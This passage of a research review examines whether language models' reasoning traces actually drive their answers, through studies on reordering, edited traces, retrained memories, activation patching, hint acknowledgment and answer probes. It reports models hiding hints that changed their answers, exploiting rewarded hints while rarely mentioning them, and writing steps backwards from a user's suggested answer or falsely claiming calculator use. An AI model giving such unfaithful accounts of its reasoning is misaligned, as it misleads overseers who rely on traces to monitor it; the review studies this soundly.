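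In the logic problems, a model has to search the list for a usable rule at every step, and the order of the list affects each search. A finished trace already contains the outcomes of these searches. If this explanation is right, order should matter in proportion to the work the model has left. That fits the results for code, where the model has to assemble a program from the trace before it can answer, and the large losses when both the prose and the answer are hidden.

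A difference between old and new models can't explain the whole contrast, because GPT-OSS-120B shows both effects. It was one of the four models whose accuracy changed with the order of statements in Es-sebbani et al.'s problems, but reordering the lines in its AIME traces had almost no effect. He et al. found that training on permuted premises raises accuracy, which suggests that models can learn to handle an unhelpful order.

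Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues required a valid proof, while the AIME test required only the right number. With 12 rules in backward order, GPT-4-turbo never wrongly rejected the conclusion, and all of its errors were invented facts or rules. Reversing the rules would not have lowered its score if it had only had to judge whether the conclusion was true. Shuffling the rules did lead to wrong rejections, in up to 10.5% of cases, so scoring does not explain the whole contrast.

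The hidden-answer test is somewhat weak support. Hiding the answer gives the model something to work out again, so the order of the lines should have started to matter. It didn't until the prose was hidden too, perhaps because only one easy step was missing. A better test would use the same problems to compare shuffling the premises before a model reasons with shuffling the trace it writes. Hiding progressively more of the intermediate results in that trace would show whether order matters more when the model has more left to work out.

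### Restoring the original order

A model could also handle scrambled text by reordering it internally. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) investigated this in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* with questions that require two facts, one linking A to B and the other linking B to C. They shuffled the words within each fact but left the facts in place, so the test concerns grammar within a sentence, not the order of premises.

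On multiple-choice science questions, the shuffling made little difference to LLaMA 2 or Flan-T5. The models may well have known those answers already, so Mehrafarin and colleagues also used Bamboogle, a set of questions that the models could rarely answer without the facts. Shuffling the words lowered the word-overlap score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 from 74 to 63, and that of Flan-T5 from 96 to 77. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe this effect as minimal, but a loss of 19 points seems larger than that.

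Much of the models' remaining success on shuffled text came from recognizable names and dates. A model can often answer a "When" question by finding the only date in the text. After Mehrafarin and colleagues turned the names and dates into gibberish, shuffling the words lowered LLaMA 2's score from 49 to 10 and Flan-T5's from 97 to 59. The type of answer was therefore a predictive source that remained available after shuffling, and the models depended on it more once the sentences no longer made sense.

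When asked only to restore the shuffled sentences, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences. Silent restoration is therefore unlikely to explain these two models' results, although a model might recover enough of a sentence's meaning without being able to reproduce it word for word. Both models are small and old by present standards.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot put a shuffled sequence back in order within the positions that the input occupies. This holds for any number of layers, even though the network also receives a description of how the sequence was shuffled. Suppose the original is A B C and the network sees C A B. The first position should end up holding A, but A is to its right, where the mask hides it.

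A language model can still write out the restored text, because the whole shuffled sequence is to its left when it starts writing. It can retrieve A first, then B, then C. Alur and colleagues similarly prove that a two-layer network can place the restored sequence in blank scratch tokens that follow the input. The impossibility result therefore limits rearranging text in place, and has little bearing on what a model can do in a reasoning trace. It doesn't explain the failures that Mehrafarin and colleagues observed either, since their models wrote their answers after the shuffled text. Flan-T5 is also an encoder–decoder model, a design that Alur and colleagues suggest may not have this limitation.

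The scratch-token result suggests another reason why reasoning might reduce the effect of premise order. A model can attend to all of the premises from every token it writes after the problem. Alur and colleagues conjecture that such tokens could help even when they contain no useful intermediate results.

### Confidence in disrupted steps

Developers sometimes have a model write several traces and keep the one in which it was most confident. If a model predicts each step from the earlier steps it depends on, disrupting those steps should make confidence a worse guide to which trace is right. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this with three models of up to 8 billion parameters, choosing among ten traces for each question. One of their measures of confidence is the average over all tokens in a trace of

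log p(token | question, earlier steps, earlier tokens in the same step).

In the disrupted version, they removed the earlier steps from the condition, so that the model scored each step as if it came directly after the question. They also tried removing the question, shuffling the steps and having a much smaller model do the scoring. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers, averaged over five benchmarks:

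| Model that wrote the traces | Undisturbed | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Steps shuffled | Small model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 28.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32.4% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 34.6% | 30.7% |

Kim and Kim report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, but the averages in their text do not match those in their tables, which show drops of up to 5 points. Accuracy on individual benchmarks changed more. With shuffled steps, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.0% to 44.4%, and Phi's rose from 21.7% to 27.8%. The tables are also inconsistent with each other, giving average scores of about 33% and 90% on the same school mathematics benchmark. Even so, most of the drops are small for such severe changes, and Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mainly reflects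 how fluent each step is on its own.

They propose a new score, ordinary confidence minus half of the disrupted confidence, to isolate what the earlier steps contribute. They write that it selects slightly better answers than ordinary confidence, but in their table it does slightly worse on all five benchmarks when the traces are undisturbed.

The experiment measures only how confidence ranks the ten traces. Hiding the earlier steps could make every later step much less predictable without changing the ranking, if predictability fell by about the same amount in all ten traces. The results are therefore a reason to be wary of using confidence to judge reasoning quality, but they don't show that the models ignore earlier steps when predicting later ones. A more direct test would measure how much the probability of each step falls when the earlier steps it depends on are hidden.

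## Interventions on where the final answer comes from

Shuffling the lines of a reasoning trace tests whether their order matters when the model reads its answer from the trace, but the model may instead get its answer from the question, its weights or a hint in the prompt. The trace and these other sources usually give the same answer, so an experimenter has to make them give different answers to find out which one the model uses.

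In the a, b, c calculation, changing the written value of b tests whether the model takes its final answer from the trace or from the question. To test whether the answer comes from memory, an experimenter can first train the model to answer 20 instead of 14 without writing any reasoning. If the model then writes a correct trace but still answers 20, the answer came from its weights.

A hint works differently because the model reads it before writing the trace. If the prompt suggests 16 and the model answers 16, the hint may have changed the answer directly, or it may have changed the trace, from which the model then read the answer. Memory can also affect the answer through the trace. Editing a finished trace therefore tests only whether the model reads its answer from the trace, not where the trace came from.

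### Early tests with edited traces and biased prompts

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited models' reasoning traces in four ways. They cut the trace short, inserted a mistake and regenerated the rest, reworded the beginning and regenerated the rest, or replaced the whole trace with ellipses. The models relied heavily on the trace on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. In a 2023 experiment described in the essay *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Gao changed a number in an intermediate step of arithmetic problems by up to 3, and some GPT models still gave the right answer.

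In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The bias influenced the models' explanations, which could misrepresent the real reason for an answer.

When a model gives the same answer without its reasoning trace, the result is hard to interpret. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, criticise Lanham and colleagues' measure for this reason. A model that can answer a question without reasoning will probably give the same answer when its trace is missing, so a more capable model can seem less faithful simply because the question is easier for it.

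An answer that changes when the reasoning trace is altered is also ambiguous evidence, because a model may follow a misleading trace that someone supplies even if it doesn't need its own. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Yet a wrong trace changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms for every model, even though reasoning improved accuracy least on that task.

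Later designs vary both the edit and the instructions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses another model to write a plausible but wrong next step. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the strictest prompt instructs the model to follow an edited block of reasoning even when it contradicts common sense. This tests whether a model can use the block when told to, not whether it normally does.

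An edit might also change a model's behaviour because the model detects that the text was altered. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models detect such edits with only very modest accuracy, and no better in their own traces than in other models'. This makes the problem less worrying, although a model could still react to an odd passage without identifying it as an edit.

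### A wrong answer in memory and a misleading cue in the trace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested whether final answers follow memory or the reasoning trace when the two conflict, using 11 open reasoning models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. They mainly used multiple-choice questions, and for each model kept only the questions it already answered correctly.

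To change the trace, they added a misleading cue to the end of the model's reasoning, such as a statement that a reliable expert suggests answer B. They let the model continue and counted how often it gave the suggested answer. To change memory, they fine-tuned the model to answer each question, without reasoning, with the wrong answer it already considered most likely. They then let it reason freely and counted how often it gave the trained answer. In a third experiment, they gave the fine-tuned model its original trace with an added cue that pointed either to the trained answer or to a different wrong one.

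After the retraining, models that had to answer immediately gave the trained answer to between 87.5% and 97.5% of the questions, depending on the subject. The retraining left other knowledge largely intact. When the model could reason, its accuracy on unrelated subjects was 71.3% before retraining and 71.6% after. Wang and colleagues report equally high rates for reworded questions, but those figures match the original ones in every subject. They may have been copied by mistake, because a sample of 50 questions, the size the paper describes, can't produce a rate of 97.5%.

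Both changes affected every model. These are the results for questions with short free-form answers, which Wang and colleagues used to check the multiple-choice results:

| Model | Wrong answer in memory only | Cue in trace only | Both, same wrong answer | Both, different answers: followed cue | Both, different answers: followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
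| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

When the cue and the trained answer agreed, the models gave that answer more often than with either change alone. When they disagreed, three of the four models followed the cue more often than memory. The exception was R1-Qwen-7B. Strangely, a cue for a different answer seems to have nearly doubled its use of memory, so the last two figures in its row may be swapped. On mathematics and logic questions, the same model followed the cue 76.2% of the time and memory 5.9%.

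Both the cue and memory had less influence in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. They also had less influence on larger models, and on models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning rather than by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. But the distilled models and the others differ in more than their training method. A fairer comparison applies reinforcement learning to one distilled model and tests it before and after:

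| Model, on mathematics and logic | Followed cue | Followed memory | Accuracy without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% |
| With reinforcement learning and unlearning | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% |
| With reinforcement learning and unlearning | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% |

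Wang and colleagues added unlearning, which is extra training to forget memorised answers, so that models couldn't earn the reward for a correct answer by recalling it. Unlearning reduced both kinds of influence a little further in both models. On other subjects, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points over reinforcement learning alone. But reinforcement learning increased the influence of memory on R1-Qwen-7B, contrary to the paper's general conclusion.

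Retraining a model on an answer often changed its trace as well. Before retraining, R1-Qwen-7B correctly placed the Krebs cycle in the mitochondrial matrix. After learning a wrong answer, it wrote a trace that went back and forth between two locations and settled on the space between the mitochondrial membranes. Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, and found more of it in distilled models and in smaller ones. In these cases the final answer could have come directly from memory or from a trace that memory had distorted. The paper's measure of memory's influence combines both routes.

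Wang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. In R1-Llama-8B, the heads whose activations best predicted the outcome were in layers 12 to 16. They ran the retrained model with the top 5% of heads set to their activations from the original model. This restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads, so these heads carry the effect of the retraining. It is less certain that they also determine whether the answer comes from memory or the trace, because the test changed only memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of similar models that attend to the reasoning when the model writes its answer (*From Reasoning to Answer*).

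### What following the cue reveals

Wang and colleagues treat a model that rarely follows the cue as more confident in its own reasoning, and call it reasoning-dominant if it also rarely follows memory. But a model can follow the cue only by reading it in the trace, so a high rate is also evidence that the text of the trace determines the answer. A model that never used its trace would follow the cue 0% of the time and appear perfectly confident, so the cue rate alone can't distinguish it from a model that compared the cue with its earlier reasoning and rejected it.

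The memory results are better evidence than a low cue rate that the answer readout uses the trace. In mathematics and logic, the retrained model gave the trained answer 97.5% of the time when it had to answer immediately. When the context held the original trace and a conflicting cue, R1-Llama-8B gave the trained answer only 38.1% of the time, and R1-Qwen-7B only 5.9%. Something in that text must usually have outweighed memory.

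The effect of reinforcement learning on R1-Qwen-7B looks different under the two readings. The share of cases in which the model followed either the cue or memory fell from 82.1% to 58.7%, so it resisted interference more often, presumably by keeping its original answer. But memory's share of the successful interference rose from 7% to 39%.

The cue is also a poor substitute for a step in a derivation, because a model can accept an expert's opinion without reasoning from the lines before it. Moving the cue from the beginning of the trace to the end raised the rate at which models followed it by only 1 to 6 points. Changing the value of b in the a, b, c calculation would be a stricter test, since the model would have to double the new value to get its answer.

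### Replacing the activations of the trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervened on activations instead of text. They ran a model on a question with and without a trace. They then repeated the run with the trace, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from the run without it. If the answer depends on the replaced activations, its probability should fall. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace.

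Let D be the fall in the log-probability of the answer, counted as zero if the probability rises. The CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

CMI = max(0, D(trace) − D(control)) / (D(trace) + D(control)).

The index runs from 0, when replacing the trace does no more damage than the control, to 1, when replacing the trace does damage and the control does none. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the index to 0 when the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and never let the denominator go below 0.001.

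For example, suppose D(trace) is 0.7 and D(control) is 0.1. The first intervention roughly halves the probability of the answer, the second lowers it by about a tenth, and the index is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Falls of 0.007 and 0.001 also give 0.75, although both change the answer's probability by less than 1%. The index therefore measures how specific an effect is to the trace, but not how large it is.

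These are averages over all layers for 20 yes-or-no questions from a dataset called StrategyQA:

| Model | Mean index | Average share of layers above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.045 | 5.1% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
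| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but has a much lower index, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's training in reasoning. They describe values near zero as a possible bypass, in which the model reaches its answer without using the trace. They also caution that attention can move information out of the trace in an early layer, after which changing the trace's activations in later layers has no effect. A model that takes all the information it needs from the trace in early layers could therefore have a low average.

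A more basic problem is that the models didn't write these traces. For StrategyQA, the "trace" was a list of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, and a larger model might already know the facts. On ten questions about common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero, but the trace was only the instruction "Let's think step by step", so it contained no reasoning for a model to use or bypass.

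The school mathematics problems are more informative because each came with a worked solution. For DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, the index ranged from 0 (on five of the 20 problems) to 0.868. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the index rises when a problem requires more calculation, but the pattern is loose. Of the two problems to whose answers the model assigned the lowest probability given only the question, one had an index of 0.575 and the other 0.

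Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead studied what answers with and without a trace have in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, and removed the features that were active in both cases. This lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of random features. But they included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, so some of the shared features may represent that answer. Removing those features would lower its probability even if the model never used its trace.

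### Hints that the trace does not mention

Hint studies test whether a reasoning trace mentions something that changed the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions that pointed to wrong answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen, Benton and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. The models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

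Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. A hint counted as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the suggested one. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints below. Two classifiers then checked the traces. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. The other classifier first searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to three other models.

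| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
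| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Nearly every trace that the professor influenced seems to have mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half relied on that opinion. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Within Young's study, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

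Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. Any change to a prompt can make a model switch answers, and some switches will match the hint by chance. In those cases, there was no influence for the trace to mention. Such cases would matter most for weak hints, and the claim about an earlier conversation changed the fewest answers and had the lowest acknowledgment rate. A control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how common these chance matches are.

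By a simple keyword count, 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and none of its responses. Young describes this gap as suppression, though a short response may leave out most of the reasoning whether or not there was a hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. If the hint changes which steps a model chooses and the model then reads its answer from those steps, the trace is an incomplete explanation but still the direct source of the answer. To tell whether this has happened, researchers have to find out how the hint affected the steps.

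### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Researchers at Anthropic traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They approximated the network with interpretable features and mapped how strongly each feature influenced other features and the next token. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do reliably without a tool. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked it out by hand and got 4.

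The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The map showed that features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 together activated a feature for 4/5, or 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new answer.

The model writes 0.8 and multiplies it by 5 to get 4, but it derived the 0.8 by starting from 4 and dividing by 5. The conclusion-first version of the a, b, c calculation has the same reversal, but here the text doesn't show it, and a reader who checks the multiplication will find it correct.

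Editing the trace might not expose the problem either. If an experimenter changed 0.8 to 0.6 and the model answered 3, the answer readout would pass the test, because the model would have calculated its answer from the written value. The fault lies in the earlier step, so interventions on the trace and on the hint complement each other.

The model didn't always work backwards. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root of 64 and got the right answer whatever the user suggested. When it was given the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, but the map showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess. These are a few selected examples, and the method misses some of what the network computes, including why the model attended to the user's answer.

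### When the work has to happen in the trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) take a theoretical approach in *Ceiling of a Task*. In one forward pass, information can move through only as many sequential steps as the network has layers. A longer input widens the computation without adding steps. Each time a model writes a token and reads it back, it gains another pass, so a long trace allows many more sequential steps than a single pass.

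They call a computation shallow if its depth stays fixed and its size grows no faster than some power of the input length. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that shallow computations can reach on it. Their first theorem concerns replacing a trace with something that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler or a copy of the question. The model and the replacement together form a shallow computation, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If the model exceeded the ceiling with its own trace, the extra accuracy came from the trace's content.

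The locality theorem concerns the answer readout. For any transformer, there is a fixed limit on depth and size such that, whatever the task and however an experimenter edits the trace,

accuracy after the edit ≤ best accuracy of any shallow computation, within that limit, that reads the question and the edited trace.

The proof is short because the readout is a shallow computation, so it can't do better than the best shallow computation. When the trace is not edited, the theorem implies that a model's accuracy can't exceed what a shallow computation could achieve from the question and the finished trace. If a task needs a growing number of sequential steps, a successful model must therefore have done that work by the time the trace ends, so that a shallow computation can read off the answer.

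The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the trace's length is at most polynomial in the input's length, and that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The answer must also have a fixed number of tokens, because a long answer, such as a program, takes many passes to write, and the model can do further sequential work during them. The theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but He, Fan and colleagues need one, a standard assumption in complexity theory, to show that their main test task has a low ceiling.

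The task applies a sequence of rotations to an object with 60 possible orientations, and the model has to name its final orientation. Small transformers trained to write a trace of the orientation after each rotation solved every problem of up to 128 rotations. When He, Fan and colleagues replaced the traces with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing.

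The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, but a single pass can still carry out many steps on short inputs. Without a trace, networks trained on the correct orientation at every position kept track of about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. An answer that is "easy to read off" can therefore still require dozens of steps in the answer readout. Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3.0% without a trace, even on four rotations. Four rotations are too few for the theorem to explain the failure, so the models probably hadn't learned to do this task in one pass.

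The results on ordinary mathematics agree with the theory but can't confirm it, because nobody knows the ceiling for those problems. Replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and they still solved 13% to 33%. He, Fan and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's traces short on problems from the 2024 AIME and made it answer at once. Its accuracy closely followed how often the remaining part already contained the correct answer:

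| Part of the trace kept | Correct answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| First 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| First 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

On these problems, the model seems to have rarely worked out an answer that wasn't yet in the text. GPT-OSS-120B did this much more often in the reordering tests, but there the text still contained the calculations that led to the hidden answer. Shortening a trace removes those calculations too.

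The theorems require sequential work to happen in the trace, but the trace doesn't have to describe that work. They would apply equally to a trace written in a private code, or to one whose stated argument is wrong but whose tokens still carry useful intermediate results. They also don't require the model to use the trace when a single pass can produce the answer. A model can copy the user's 4 or recall a memorised fact in one pass, so it may not have needed the trace, however long it was, on many of the multiple-choice questions in the hint and memory experiments.

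## Evidence that answers are fixed before the reasoning is written

When a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, a model has to do some of the work in its reasoning trace. On easier tasks, it may have an answer before it writes the first word, and the trace may then be post-hoc rationalization. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that a trace does not cause an answer just by coming before it.

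Researchers have looked for early answers in models' activations and behaviour, and their results bear on three separate claims. The first is that a probe can predict the answer from activations before the model has written it, and the evidence for this is strong on easy questions. The second is that the model uses this early information to produce its final answer, which is much less clear. Several experiments contradict the third and strongest claim, that the model would have given the same answer whatever reasoning it had written.

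### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso built a simple probe for five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four types of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

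The probe reads the activations at that final colon, when the model has processed the question but written nothing. Cox and colleagues sorted the activations for 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give, and calculated

w = average activation before a "yes" − average activation before a "no".

For a new question with activation x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w, and a higher score predicts "yes". Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 1) before a "no". Then w is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 0.93 and one of (1.2, 1) scores 0.77, so by this measure the first is more likely to lead to a "yes".

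They report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range of AUC over the five models, each at the layer where the probe worked best, and the models' average accuracy:

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
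| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers during the trace. That fits the differences between tasks, but not the differences between models on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A low AUC is therefore not reliable evidence that a model works out its answer during the trace.

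A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer either. One of the questions is about a soldier who speaks into an iPhone at Iwo Jima. If the activations represent the fact that the phone doesn't belong there, a probe can predict the answer from that fact alone. Cox and colleagues similarly think the probes recover general concepts, such as "impossible", which determine the answer in context.

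Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied a similar method to reasoning models. They predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, their predictions had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

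Here too, the probe may be using information from the question. One benchmark mixes requests that the available tools can handle with requests they can't. A probe that detects a mismatch between request and tools will usually predict the model's decision, even if the model hasn't made it yet.

### Following the answer through the trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, as they reasoned about multiple-choice questions. It compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace. A probe used the model's activations, giving more weight to the most useful tokens in the trace so far. Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, which was another language model, read only the text and either named the answer that the trace had reached or reported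 that there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between the rates at which the other methods and the monitor gained accuracy along the trace, where zero means that they improved together:

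| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative if the model keeps writing as though it were still deliberating after its answer can be decoded with high confidence. In one case, a probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and then went through all four options three times.

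The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the experiment doesn't test. At the start of an easy question, the trace contains nothing for the monitor to read, so a gap between the probe and the monitor is bound to appear if the model can answer without reasoning. Some of the later deliberation also seems to be real. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or suddenly realised something were less than half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the rest). On a question about Python, the probe favoured the option that was right for Python 2 until step 38, when the trace began to discuss how Python 3 differs and both the model's answer and the probe's prediction changed. Across many traces, however, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent relationship between when such steps occurred and when the probe's prediction shifted.

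Probes inside a trace may also pick up only the next option to be mentioned when they seem to have found the final answer. When the model weighs several options in a trace, it names them, and just before each name appears, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the next option the model would name and another to predict its final answer. They tested both at positions where the model was about to name a wrong option and had not yet mentioned the right one. On artificial puzzles, the first probe identified the next option named by Qwen3.5-4B 96.6% of the time. The second probe, using the same activations, identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

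An exploratory test replaced the activations just before the model mentioned one option with those from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other option 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. So information about which option the model will mention next can be easy to decode, and can control the next words, without determining the final answer.

They also tried to reproduce early decoding on MMLU-Redux with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common letter (26.7%). Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. This is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues' result, because the probe could use only 64 tokens at a time, and Boppana and colleagues had found that early decoding worked less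 well in smaller models.

Han and colleagues found the opposite of their puzzle result when they tested MMLU questions with a probe that could use the whole trace so far. Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The probe's accuracy on the final answer was already 40 points above the baseline before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was predicting the model's own choice. This experiment differed from the puzzle experiment in its model, questions, positions and probe, and an attempt to find out which differences mattered failed because some probes didn't train properly.

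This objection is weaker for a probe at the end of the prompt, where the next words usually begin an argument. The main uncertainty there is whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Steering the answer

Activation steering tests for use by adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs. At one layer, Cox and colleagues replaced the activation x at every token after the prompt with

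x + αw,

where w is the probe's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". As a control, they added random directions of the same length, at right angles to w.

For every model and task, steering along w flipped more answers than steering along random directions, which served as the control. The control often flipped many answers too, approaching the 50% expected when a model can no longer do the task and guesses. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers.

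Steering often changed the reasoning too. One model, when asked about a sentence on Lionel Messi, normally stated a true fact and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model stated correct premises but gave an answer that contradicted them.

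Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified the traces that came with flipped answers. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as correct premises with an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be mistakes, since every answer was wrong. More than half of the sampled flips therefore came with incoherent reasoning, which suggests that the steering often damaged the steered model's reasoning in general, as well as changing its answer.

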